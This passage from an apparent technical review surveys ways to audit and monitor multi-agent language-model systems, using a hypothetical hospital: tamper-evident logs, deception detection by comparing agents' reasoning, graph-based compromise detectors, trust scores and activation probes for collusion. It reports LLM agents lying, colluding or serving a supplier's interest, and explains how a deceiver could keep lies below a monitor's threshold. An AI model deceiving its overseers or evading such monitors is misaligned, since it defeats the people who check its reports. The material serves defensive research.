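An append-only log accepts new entries but provides no way to edit old ones. That protects against ordinary users, but an administrator or intruder may be able to get at the underlying file. Many designs therefore chain the entries together with fingerprints. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the function that computes a fingerprint, the log stores

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

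with each entry. Suppose someone changes "without review" to "reviewed" in the first entry of the hospital's record. Its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint that depends on it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small program that recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. To prevent this, the hospital could send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. A forger would then have to alter the auditor's copy as well. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this purpose, so that outsiders can check the log without trusting its operator. But its guarantee covers only the events that reach the recorder. Independent records such as the pharmacy's are useful because they can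 reveal an important message that is missing from an intact chain.

If only the hospital controls the log, the heart adviser's supplier can claim that the hospital invented an incriminating report. A signature made with the supplier's private key refutes that claim, unless someone has stolen the key. Signing also stopped most forged messages in the six-agent test described earlier. But the hospital must then issue keys, replace them and withdraw them when an agent leaves.

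These protections are still uncommon. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evident or signed records in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. Processing time is unlikely to be the reason. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured a chained log at about 44,600 entries a second on a single processor core. Adding entries this way took 93 times as long as adding them to a plain list, but it is still far faster than any language model works.

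*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a delay of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per entry. If the hospital's agents answered 2,000 questions a day, with 50 entries per question, the log would grow by about 51 megabytes a day, or 19 gigabytes a year. The text of the messages and documents would take more space, and checking that text with language models would take far more computing than recording it.

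### Full messages or metadata

The hospital could store every message in full, or only metadata such as the sender, recipient, time, source and fingerprint. Metadata is enough to reveal that the retriever has started writing to the ordering agent, which it should never do, or that all four advisers relied on document 318. But a monitor needs the full text to detect that an adviser changed 250 mg to 500 mg, or that a summary left out five trials.

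A sensible compromise is to store the log and the full content separately. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a design in which most fields of the log are identifiers, labels and fingerprints. Each time an agent condenses its history to save space, the log records which identifiers and constraints the summary kept or dropped, and points to the full transcript. A simple program can check the identifiers without a language model. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts the content by default and lets the operator disclose one event at a time, so the pharmacist could open the kidney adviser's report without seeing the rest of the patient's file.

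A fingerprint can reveal the original text if that text is easy to guess. An antibiotic has only a few plausible doses, so anyone who obtained the fingerprint of "500 mg twice a day" could compute the fingerprint of each likely dose until one matched. Adding a secret random number to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

### Local or central observation

Records can stay with each agent or go to a central monitor. A local monitor can keep a detailed history of one adviser and its neighbours, and a break-in exposes only that part of the system. Local records also protect an outside supplier's trade secrets. But with local records alone, nobody sees the whole path. In the example of the doctored guideline, a monitor beside the kidney adviser would record a fairly accurate summary of a page, and one beside the coordinator would record four opinions that agree. Only someone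 who can combine the records will notice that the opinions share a source.

Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the Australian government recommends central oversight through "control towers", along with decision records that auditors can inspect. *SoK* notes that the wider view this gives can improve detection, but that it may rely on coarser records and that it concentrates sensitive data and control in one place.

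The hospital would probably do best to store metadata centrally and message text locally. The central monitor could spot the shared source from the metadata and then request the few passages it needed. The hospital's router should hold the local copy, because if an adviser kept the only copy of its own messages, a dishonest supplier could delete them.

### How long to keep the records

False content can remain in shared memory for months before an agent uses it. If the hospital deletes its provenance records after 30 days, it may find a dangerous entry and be unable to tell who wrote it. It should therefore keep the provenance of each memory entry for at least as long as it keeps the entry and anything derived from it. Patients' privacy is a reason to delete the text of messages much sooner, unless an investigation is under way.

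Deleting data conflicts with keeping a log that nobody can change. Wang and colleagues point out that reducing the data in a record can remove the material an auditor would want to check. If the chain contains only fingerprints, the hospital can delete a patient's text and still prove that no one has reordered or removed the entries, but it can no longer show what the deleted text said.

Agents should have no say in deleting logs. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends holding any request to delete logs until a human reviewer approves it. The hospital could delete expired text on a fixed schedule and require approval for any other deletion.

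### Privacy and power

The records can still expose private information after the text is removed. If the coordinator asks the interactions adviser about an HIV drug, the metadata alone may reveal the patient's diagnosis. The records also show which doctors reject the system's advice and how long each takes to decide. A manager could use this to pressure doctors who disagree with the system, which would weaken one of the last checks on a false recommendation.

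Whoever runs the central log gains power over the suppliers. The operator can see how the suppliers' products behave, choose which incidents to investigate, and decide what evidence to show in a dispute. An attacker who took over the log would have the same power and could also hide entries from the monitor.

Dividing the work reduces these risks. One team could run the log, another could hold the keys to the encrypted text, and an outside auditor could keep the fingerprints. Suppliers could receive signed copies of the entries about their own agents. The hospital should also log every search of the records, including searches by its own managers, and let the auditor see who searched for what.

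## Finding a deceiver by comparing agents' reasoning

With good records, the hospital can trace the heart adviser's opinion to its sources. But a supplier that wants to discredit a rival's antibiotic can cite respectable sources, so the hospital also needs a way to judge the opinion before anyone knows the right answer. It can check whether the adviser would normally say this, given what the other advisers are saying. Eugene Santos, an engineer at Dartmouth College, developed this idea between 2004 and 2020, first with Gregory Johnson and then with Deqing Li.

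In their 2004 work challenging the assumption of good faith, Santos and Johnson aimed to detect, classify and correct attempts at deception. To detect deception, they used an algorithm from collaborative filtering, the technique shops use to recommend products based on other customers' tastes.

### Predicting an agent's opinion from its neighbours

Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues built the algorithm for Usenet, an early network of discussion boards (*GroupLens*, 1994). Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the program predicted how much each reader would like unopened articles, on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. A monitor already has the heart adviser's opinion, so it uses the same method to calculate what that opinion should have been and compares the two.

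The monitor begins by measuring how closely the heart adviser's past opinions moved with those of each other adviser, or neighbour. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, a paper first issued in 1998, give this weight as the Pearson correlation,

wᵢ = Σ (vₐ − v̄ₐ)(vᵢ − v̄ᵢ) / √[Σ (vₐ − v̄ₐ)² × Σ (vᵢ − v̄ᵢ)²].

Here vₐ is the heart adviser's opinion on a past case, vᵢ is the neighbour's, and a bar marks an agent's average. The sums run over the cases on which both gave an opinion. The weight is close to 1 if their opinions tend to be above their own averages on the same cases, close to −1 if one tends to be above its average when the other is below, and near 0 if their opinions are unrelated. Two advisers' opinions can correlate perfectly without agreeing, for example if one always gives a probability 0.2 lower than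 the other.

The prediction for a new case starts from the heart adviser's average and adjusts it by how far each neighbour has moved from its own:

predicted value = v̄ₐ + Σ wᵢ (vᵢ − v̄ᵢ) / Σ |wᵢ|.

Suppose each adviser states the probability that the rival's antibiotic is safe for a patient. The heart adviser's average is 0.5, and its neighbours have these invented figures.

| Neighbour | Weight | Average opinion | Opinion now | Weight × change |
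|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections adviser | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Kidney adviser | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Interactions adviser | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.38, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.7. The predicted value is therefore 0.5 + 0.38/1.7, or about 0.72. The interactions adviser is slightly more pessimistic than usual, which raises the prediction because this adviser tends to lean the opposite way from the heart adviser.

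The heart adviser reports 0.1. If the errors in past predictions for this adviser had a standard deviation of 0.15, the report is about 4.2 standard deviations below the prediction. Li and Santos, in their later experiment, treated any report more than three standard deviations from its prediction as suspicious.

Many detectors compare each agent with the majority instead, as the defence in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) does. An adviser that often disagrees with the others would constantly set off such a detector. With the GroupLens formula, the monitor predicts further disagreement from the adviser's record, so a sudden agreement might look odd. Li and Santos defend this choice by arguing that deception is a departure from the speaker's own beliefs, not from public opinion or the facts. It also gives some protection to honest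 dissent, but none to an adviser that dissents for the first time because it alone has seen a new test result.

The weights require a lot of past data. An early trial of a forerunner of GroupLens suggested that seven people might be too few to get the full benefit, and the hospital has only four advisers. In a later trial, the predictions became useful only after a start-up period. After ten shared cases, two advisers whose opinions are unrelated will show a correlation above 0.33 or below -0.33 about a third of the time.

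GroupLens also kept separate ratings for each discussion board, because two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes. Li and Santos likewise calculate correlations separately for each claim. This is sensible for advisers with different specialities, but the hospital then needs enough past cases about each kind of claim.

A second deceiver can hide the first. If the infections adviser also lies, reporting 0.1 instead of 0.9, the predicted value for the heart adviser falls from 0.72 to about 0.35. The heart adviser's report of 0.1 is then only 1.6 standard deviations from the prediction. The same happens if the infections adviser is honest but has read a falsified guideline.

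In 2010, Santos and Li ran preliminary experiments on several deceivers and on unintentional errors. In their main experiments, they found the method effective and showed how different factors changed the detection rate. They also argued that there was plenty of room to improve on human judgement, since people detect lies only slightly better than chance and training hardly helps.

### Comparing an agent with others who agree with it

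An unexpected opinion can have innocent explanations, so a large gap alone does not show that the heart adviser lied. Li and Santos (2011), in *Deception detection in human reasoning*, therefore proposed looking for the reasoning behind an inconsistency and using it to estimate how likely deception was. They added a second comparison the following year.

Their 2012 model links the agents in two networks. The correlation network links agents whose opinions on a particular claim have moved together, and supplies the prediction described above. The consensus network links agents that have reached the same conclusion. If the heart adviser concludes that the rival's antibiotic is too dangerous, the monitor compares the adviser's supporting claims with those of honest agents that reached the same conclusion on other occasions or from other evidence.

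One network yields an inconsistency score, which is the distance between a claim and what the agent would normally say. The other yields an implausibility score, which Li and Santos call untruthfulness. It is the distance between the claim and what honest agents with the same conclusion would say. An agent that has honestly changed its mind is inconsistent, but it argues much like others who hold its new view. An agent with an original argument may score as implausible even when it is arguing the way it usually does.

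Deceptive reports and reports with random errors tend to score on both measures, so Li and Santos needed another way to tell them apart.

### Reasoning backwards from a conclusion

Researchers found that honest and deceptive agents reason in a different order. An honest agent starts from the evidence and works towards a conclusion, whereas a deceiver chooses the conclusion first and adjusts its claims to support it.

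Suppose the heart adviser's goal is to get the hospital to reject the rival's drug. It reports that the drug disturbs the heart rhythm, that the patient's heart tracing is borderline, and that low potassium increases the risk. It doesn't address a note that the patient took the same drug last year without problems. An honest adviser that judged the drug dangerous would probably have tried to explain that note.

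Li and Santos expect the false claims to spread through closely related parts of the argument. Once the adviser has misreported the tracing, it must also adjust what it says about potassium to keep its story consistent. These adjustments become smaller further from the central claims. Random errors have no such pattern and can turn up anywhere.

They also expect a deceiver's claims to become less implausible as they become more inconsistent. The adviser greatly altered the claims about the tracing and the potassium to make them sound right, but the detail it neglected, last year's prescription, sounds wrong. This pattern can fail if a liar embellishes points that an honest agent would not bother to mention. A random error, by contrast, usually makes a claim unlike what that agent, or any honest agent, would say.

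Finally, a deceiver's altered claims should support its conclusion, whereas a mistake is as likely to weaken an adviser's case as to strengthen it. Given the conclusion and the undisputed evidence, the monitor should be able to predict which way a deceptive adviser has changed each claim.

### A fictional court case

Li and Santos tested these three expectations on a fictional court case in which one party lies. They represented the liar's beliefs as a Bayesian network of 16 claims. A second network, representing an honest person in the same position, differed only in the starting probabilities of two claims.

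To generate the lie, they entered the liar's desired conclusion into its network as if it were established evidence and used the network to calculate probabilities for the other claims. They then converted these probabilities into true, false or unknown. For comparison, they generated stories containing errors by randomly changing finished claims.

Li and Santos also created 29 honest agents for the monitor to compare with the liar, 19 by making small changes to the liar's network and 10 by making small changes to the honest person's. They ran every agent's network, including the liar's, 100 times on varying evidence to build a history, which they assumed contained no deception.

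| Measure | Deceptive story | Stories with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Altered claims more than three standard deviations from prediction | 8 of 9 | not reported |
| Correlation between inconsistency and implausibility | −0.52 | 0.31 to 0.98 |
| Altered claims that serve the conclusion | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 |

The prediction step did very well. The one altered claim it missed was 2.93 standard deviations off, just inside the threshold. Three claims that the liar had not altered were all within half a standard deviation. Four others counted as fixed evidence and had no score. The figure of 0 of 3 comes from one randomly chosen story, but Li and Santos report that most of the stories with errors gave the same result.

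Implausibility was a much weaker clue. Three of the liar's claims differed from the honest person's, and the largest difference was only 1.59 standard deviations. Li and Santos attribute this to the similarity of the two networks, which made the liar unusually credible.

### How far the experiment supports the method

One simulated story cannot establish a detection rate, and Li and Santos do not report how often the monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. The setting also made detection easier, because most of the honest agents were near copies of the liar and could predict its honest opinions unusually well. The liar had a record of 100 honest cases, which a planted adviser would lack.

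The correlation of −0.52 is fragile because it is based on 12 claims and is negative only because of two neglected details. In the published figures, the other ten claims correlate at about +0.35, which is within the range for random errors. The theory predicts that neglected details will expose a liar, but a liar that had attended to two more details could have removed this clue.

The result for altered claims that serve the conclusion is partly circular. Li and Santos produced the lie by feeding the conclusion into a network, then checked whether a monitor could predict the altered claims from that conclusion, so it is unsurprising that most matched. A human or a language model might lie differently, for example by inventing a single fact and changing nothing else.

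The biggest difficulty is in how the study compares deception with error. Li and Santos added random changes after the reasoning had finished, but real mistakes often enter at the beginning. If an honest heart adviser reads a forged trial that links the rival's antibiotic to heart trouble, it will take a borderline tracing and low potassium more seriously and conclude that the patient should have a different drug. Its claims will depart from its record, shift together and all support the conclusion, as a liar's would. The details a liar neglects might still distinguish the two, since an honest adviser would have a reason to address last year's prescription.

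The method would therefore probably mistake many deceived agents for deceivers. An alarm would still help the hospital, because something false has entered the argument. But the hospital would need the provenance record to learn whether the falsehood came from the adviser or the library.

### Real speakers and real reviews

In the last paper in the series, *Discriminating deception from truth and misinformation*, Li and Santos (2020) again tried to recognise intent from patterns of reasoning, but moved beyond simulated stories. According to Bonette (2019), in *Dartmouth Engineers Develop New Way to Know Liars' Intent*, they used a 2009 survey of 100 people's opinions on controversial topics and a 2011 collection of 800 real and 400 fictitious reviews of the same 20 hotels.

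Real people provide a better test than a network that reasons according to the theory. However, fictitious reviews are inventions rather than honest mistakes, so the hotel data can show whether a method separates truth from invention but are little help in testing whether it separates lies from errors. Bonette also reports that the amount of data needed on each speaker's past arguments still limited the method. Someone who reviews a single hotel provides almost no past arguments to compare.

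Santos told The Dartmouth in 2019 that extracting all the arguments from a story by computer was still an open problem, and that data from people who deceive were hard to collect. Language models have since made extracting arguments much easier. The hospital could avoid most of that work by requiring each adviser to submit a list of its main claims with probabilities, but an adviser can leave a claim off its list to keep the monitor from checking it.

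A monitor can also be misled if it assumes that agents want what they appear to ask for. Bonette describes an example from the 2020 paper. In the film *Ocean's Eleven*, thieves tell a casino owner that they will take only half his money if he does not call the police. They expect him to call anyway, and then enter disguised as the police. A monitor that took their request at face value would wrongly conclude that they did not want him to call. An adviser might similarly raise an exaggerated objection because it expects the coordinator to overrule it.

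### Lies that stay below the threshold

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan objected more generally in The Dartmouth that deceivers learn what a detector looks for and adapt. Li and Santos had argued that reasoning is harder to disguise than wording, because a liar who wants to stay consistent must keep track of what others believe and expect. They drew on research showing that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. This effort may seriously hinder a person under questioning, but a language model can draft several versions of an argument and choose the least suspicious.

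The heart adviser in the worked example could report 0.28 instead of 0.1 without raising an alarm, because 0.28 is within the threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.45, from the predicted 0.72. That report would still change "probably safe" to "probably unsafe".

Language-model agents have told small lies even when they had no detector to evade. In a simulated game in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent learned the true values of several targets and reported them to a second agent, which chose first. The first agent falsified 72 of its 128 reports (56%), most often by changing a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2. The second agent then chose worse targets and left the valuable ones for later. A monitor that looked only for large departures from the true values would have missed most of these false reports.

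Small lies can become detectable when repeated. If the heart adviser rates its owner's rivals 0.1 too low each time, each report is off by two-thirds of a standard deviation. Over 25 reports with independent errors, the average is 3.3 standard errors too low. The monitor has to separate reports on rivals' drugs from reports on the owner's drug, because an adviser that also rates its owner's drug 0.1 too high would otherwise appear unbiased.

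Even this fails if the adviser has been dishonest from the start. If the monitor keeps a separate average for each drug, the bias lowers the adviser's average for the rival's drug. The prediction falls too, so it no longer differs from what the adviser says. If the monitor pools all the drugs, the adviser looks erratic and its usual error grows, which makes further lies harder to detect.

### When the neighbours are language models

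Research suggests that language models may be easier to predict from one another than human experts are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

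Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend has continued, the mistakes of today's much stronger models may be even more alike.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps to show which part of an opinion a monitor can predict. In its experiments, 15 small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. But after the researchers removed the error that copies of one model shared on a question, the copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, between −0.01 and 0.03. In the hospital, the neighbours could help to predict the shared part of the heart adviser's opinion, while the random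 part would limit how small a lie the monitor could notice.

The hospital could use this by creating its own neighbours. If it has access to the model behind an adviser, it can run several fresh copies on the same case and documents. Their opinions would serve the same purpose as the 19 near copies in the court case, and the spread among them would estimate the usual error without months of history. This would work best for detecting an adviser that someone had taken over by changing its instructions or memory. It would not expose a bias that the supplier had trained into the model, because every copy would share it.

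The shared errors that make the agents predictable also weaken the monitor. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. When all four advisers repeat the same falsehood, the monitor detects no gap. If three repeat it and the fourth answers correctly, the formula predicts that the fourth would be wrong too, so the monitor flags the only correct adviser.

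Model updates can also cause false alarms. When a supplier replaces the model behind the kidney adviser, the old correlations may no longer hold, and an honest adviser can look inconsistent with its past. The monitor would have to start a new history for each version, and it would have little basis for judging the adviser until that history had built up.

### Scoring answers by what they reveal about others

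A newer method also uses relations between agents' answers, but it asks how informative an answer is instead of how expected it is. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a technique called peer prediction from economics. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer, then reads another agent's answer and estimates again. The second agent's score is

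log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where the source is the agent under evaluation and the target is the agent whose answer the expert predicts. Suppose the expert gives a 40% chance that the infections adviser will call an antibiotic safe, which it does. If reading the heart adviser's honest report raises the estimate to 70%, the heart adviser scores ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56. If a false warning lowers it to 20%, the score is −0.69.

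No one needs to know whether the antibiotic is safe, and the expert can be much weaker than the agents. Language models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked in some cases where the agents were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to train a model, which restored most of the truthfulness it had lost through malicious training.

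They prove that, under certain assumptions, no agent can raise its expected score by lying when all the others are honest. One assumption is that the agents and experts begin with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. A large and varied pool of agents and experts can approximately replace this assumption, but the hospital has only four advisers. The proof covers one agent lying alone, not several coordinating their lies. It also treats the score as the only reward, so a supplier that earns more from selling its antibiotic than from a good score would still have a reason to lie.

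### Whether a language model lied or made a mistake

Santos and Li wanted to identify intent, which is harder to do with language models. A model may invent a citation because it has no access to real references. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) points out that a model may also invent one as a strategy to influence what a reader believes.

A false report seldom shows which of these happened. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that compares an agent's claim of success with an independent regrading of its work. For convenience, the paper calls the claim a lie if the regrading proves that the work failed, but it states that the check cannot show whether the agent knew of the failure. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets a stricter standard for classifying models' answers as deceptive. Even a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its final answer is not enough,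 because the model may have mixed up two options' labels or made a typo.

The Santos method would assume that a long record of honest opinions is a guide to what an agent believes. That assumption is unreliable for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. The heart adviser may give an opinion inconsistent with its record because the doctor phrased a question differently.

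The hospital could test for the supplier's influence more directly by giving the heart adviser the trial results and the patient's record with the two antibiotics labelled A and B, then repeating the case with their real names. If the adviser judged the rival's drug more harshly whenever it was named, and advisers from other companies did not, the hospital would have some evidence of bias towards the supplier. One such result would prove little, because the names may lead the adviser to draw on genuine research that the file left out, and removing them might itself change how the model interprets the task. The hospital would need to repeat the comparison over many patients and several drugs, including some in which the supplier has no financial interest.

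## Finding compromised language-model agents from their messages and internal activity

The Santos method needs a long record of each agent's opinions, expressed as numbers. The hospital won't have such a record for a newly installed adviser, and its advisers normally write sentences rather than numbers. Since 2025, researchers have built detectors that instead use the messages agents send one another, their answers to test questions, or the numbers a model computes internally while it writes.

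### Spotting an unusual agent in a graph of messages

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a multi-agent system as a graph whose nodes are the agents and whose links run from each agent to the agents it sends messages to.

After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard converts everything each agent has written so far into a vector, much as a retriever does with documents, and does the same with the messages sent along each link between agents. A graph neural network, a program that learns from networks of linked items, then repeatedly updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that write to it and of the links between them. The final vector depends on the agents and messages around an agent as well as its own words. A filter that reads one message at a time cannot take this context into account.

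The last step turns each vector into a probability that the agent is compromised. The system then cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags. If it flagged the heart adviser, the coordinator would stop receiving that adviser's messages from the next round on.

The network has to learn from labelled attacks. Wang and colleagues created these by compromising some agents in groups running on GPT-4o-mini, using an instruction to spread a wrong answer, a malicious tool output, or false entries in memory. They also tested the trained detector on groups running on four other models. The table shows the percentage of agents that gave a wrong or malicious answer in groups with one central agent. This percentage includes ordinary mistakes, which probably explain much of the high starting level in the second column.

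| Model | Instructed to mislead: at the start | After 3 rounds, no defence | After 3 rounds, with G-Safeguard | Tool attack: at the start | After 3 rounds, no defence | After 3 rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 49 | 29 | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 41 | 29 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 56 | 34 | 49 | 71 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 | 57 | 30 | 7 | 17 | 25 |
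| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 74 | 29 | 18 | 68 | 25 |

In most rows, the defence kept wrong answers close to their starting level, so it stopped them from spreading but did not correct them. The exception is the tool attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which succeeded more often with the defence than without it. This happened in all four network shapes that Wang and colleagues tried, so it is unlikely to be chance. A detector trained on another model's messages may have cut off honest agents that would otherwise have corrected the rest.

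The detector was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked on much larger ones. In a group of 65 agents, it reduced the share of wrong answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%. When the agents played different roles, it identified attackers with over 80% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how many honest agents it flagged.

### Learning only from normal conversations

The hospital has no labelled attacks on its own system, and a detector trained on past attacks may miss a new kind. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph detector without labelled attacks, using only conversations in which every agent was honest.

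BlindGuard combines three vectors for each agent, representing its latest message, the average of its neighbours' messages, and the average of the whole group's messages. To simulate attacks during training, it picks some agents at random and shifts each one's message vector by 80% of its length in a random direction. A small neural network then learns to turn the combined vectors into new ones that place normal agents close together and the altered agents far from them.

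When the system is running, an agent's score is its average similarity to the group, with the sign reversed:

score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where N is the number of agents, zᵢ is the new vector for agent i, and cos is the cosine that retrievers also use to compare vectors. Suppose the three honest advisers' vectors have a similarity of 0.9 with one another and 0.2 with the heart adviser's. Every agent has a similarity of 1 with itself. The heart adviser scores −(1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = −0.4, and each honest adviser scores −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = −0.75. The heart adviser has the highest score, so the system would cut it off first, and the others would answer again without its messages.

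If the infections adviser wrote the same way as the heart adviser, all four would score about −0.58 and the detector could not separate the two honest advisers from the two dishonest ones. The method therefore assumes that compromised agents are a minority. Like the Santos method, it can also flag an honest adviser that has new evidence.

Miao and colleagues evaluated the scores by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. For groups of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, BlindGuard's AUC was between 60% and 94%, depending on the attack and the shape of the network. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks, reached at least 94% in every case. Without a defence, 33% to 50% of agents ended up wrong or malicious on common-sense questions, compared with 22% to 30% under BlindGuard and about 19%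 under G-Safeguard.

The order reversed when Miao and colleagues took detectors prepared for misleading instructions and tested them on a new attack, false memories. G-Safeguard's AUC was only 60% to 64%, while BlindGuard's was 73% to 79%. Labelled examples seem to help a great deal against known attacks but very little against unknown ones.

BlindGuard did worst on arithmetic problems, with an AUC of 60% to 76%, possibly because an embedding model converts correct and incorrect calculations into similar vectors. That would be a serious weakness in the hospital, where a false report might differ from a true one only in listing 500 mg instead of 250 mg.

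The tests also gave the detector the number of compromised agents, which the hospital would not know. Exactly three agents were compromised each time, and BlindGuard always flagged the three with the highest scores. For every attacker it missed, it therefore removed an honest agent from the discussion, and in a group with no attacker it would remove three honest agents. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging every agent above a fixed score. This worked about as well against misleading instructions, but less well against false memories in groups with a central agent. There, 15.7% of agents ended up wrong or malicious, compared with 9.3% when the detector was given the number to flag and 27% without a defence.

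BlindGuard raised the average time for three rounds of discussion only from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes, because the language models' writing takes up nearly all of the time. The hospital would still have to train it on its own agents' conversations. In these experiments all the agents answered the same question, whereas a kidney adviser and an interactions adviser are supposed to write about different things. A detector that had not learned this might wrongly flag them as compromised.

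### Scoring agents on questions with known answers

A trust score rates an agent on whether its answers are correct, so an unusual opinion does not count against it. In the defence by Abedini and colleagues described earlier, each agent answers ten questions with known answers. Only its initial replies count, given before it reads any other agent's, and its score is the square of the fraction it answers correctly. Eight correct answers give 0.64 and five give 0.25, so squaring widens the gap between good and poor agents.

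In the discussions that follow, the system labels every message with its sender's score. It instructs the receiving agents to add up the scores behind each answer and follow the one with the highest total, even if a majority of agents prefers another. An agent cannot see or change its own score.

Suppose the heart adviser gets one test question right and the other three advisers get eight each. The heart adviser's score is 0.01 and the four scores total 1.93, so its weight is about 0.5%, compared with 25% under equal weights. In the Friedkin–Johnsen example with a stubbornness of 0.2, this change would leave the honest advisers at about 0.02 instead of 0.5. The calculation assumes that the agents apply the weights exactly, but in practice the weights are labels in the text they read, and a model may apply them badly.

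Abedini and colleagues compared the test at the start with a second scheme, in which every agent begins with a score of 0.5 and the owner updates the scores using a random fifth of the real questions. The table shows how often an attacker that did not try to earn trust changed an honest agent's answer from right to wrong.

| Model | No trust scores | Ten test questions at the start | Updates on a random fifth of questions |
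|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% |

The test at the start helped with every model, though the smallest one remained fairly easy to mislead. Random updates helped with four models, but the attacker did better against MiniMax-M2.5 than it had without trust scores. With Qwen3-235B, combining the two schemes sharply reduced the success of an attacker that first earned a high score. But with three of the five models, that attacker still succeeded more often than an ordinary attacker did without trust scores.

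An honest but stubborn adviser keeps its influence under this scheme as long as it is usually right, because its score depends on the answers it gives before hearing the others. A stubborn kidney adviser with nine correct answers would score 0.81, the same as an open-minded one with nine. With five correct answers, it would score 0.25 and lose much of its influence despite doing nothing dishonest. Abedini and colleagues intend the scheme to reduce the influence of poor performers as well as attackers. These effects on stubborn advisers follow from the scoring rule, but the attack experiments do not test them.

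However, with only ten questions, two equally good advisers could easily end up with very different weights. An adviser that is right 85% of the time has a 20% chance of answering all ten correctly, for a score of 1, and an 18% chance of getting seven or fewer right, for a score of 0.49 or less. The hospital would also need separate questions for each speciality, since a kidney specialist may know little about heart rhythm.

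The scheme takes little extra computing but relies on people who know the answers. For the random updates, the hospital would have to establish the right answer to one real question in five, often before anyone knows how the patient has responded to treatment.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces each new word. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The usual kind is linear. It calculates

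score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights and a constant that training has adjusted until honest and deceptive examples get different scores. A probe can therefore react to a lie even if the wording gives nothing away.

Researchers first tried using probes of internal activity to detect deception in single models. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on strategic deception, including concealed insider trading and deliberately poor performance on tests. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), those probes caught lies with few false alarms, but they also reacted to honest text that merely discussed deception. Such a probe might flag the hospital's heart adviser for warning that a published trial was fraudulent.

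Such probes may not detect deception at all. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Kumar found in 2026 that probes responded to a prompt asking for deception whether or not the model then deceived. In 2025, Boxo and colleagues removed the words that named the behaviour from the text, and the AUC of their probes fell by 10 to 30 points.

### Combining the evidence from several agents

If two advisers secretly work together, neither may look very suspicious alone. Rose and colleagues run a probe on every agent and then combine the scores to judge the group as a whole. This is difficult because the monitor does not know which agents are colluding, or how many. Four advisers can form 11 different groups of two or more.

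Suppose a monitor divides the probability of each adviser's probe score if the adviser is colluding by its probability if the adviser is honest, and gets ratios of 6, 5, 0.5 and 0.2 for four advisers. If the scores are otherwise independent, a group's ratio is the product of its members' ratios. One method uses the highest group ratio, which is 6 × 5 = 30 for the first two advisers. Another averages the ratios of all 11 groups of two or more advisers, which gives about 5.7. Each method needs its own threshold. The first reacts strongly to a single suspicious pair, while the average also includes groups that look innocent.

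Simpler rules use the highest single score, or the gap between the top two scores and the rest. Rose and colleagues argue that probably no rule is best for every number of colluders and every signal strength, and none was best in all of their experiments.

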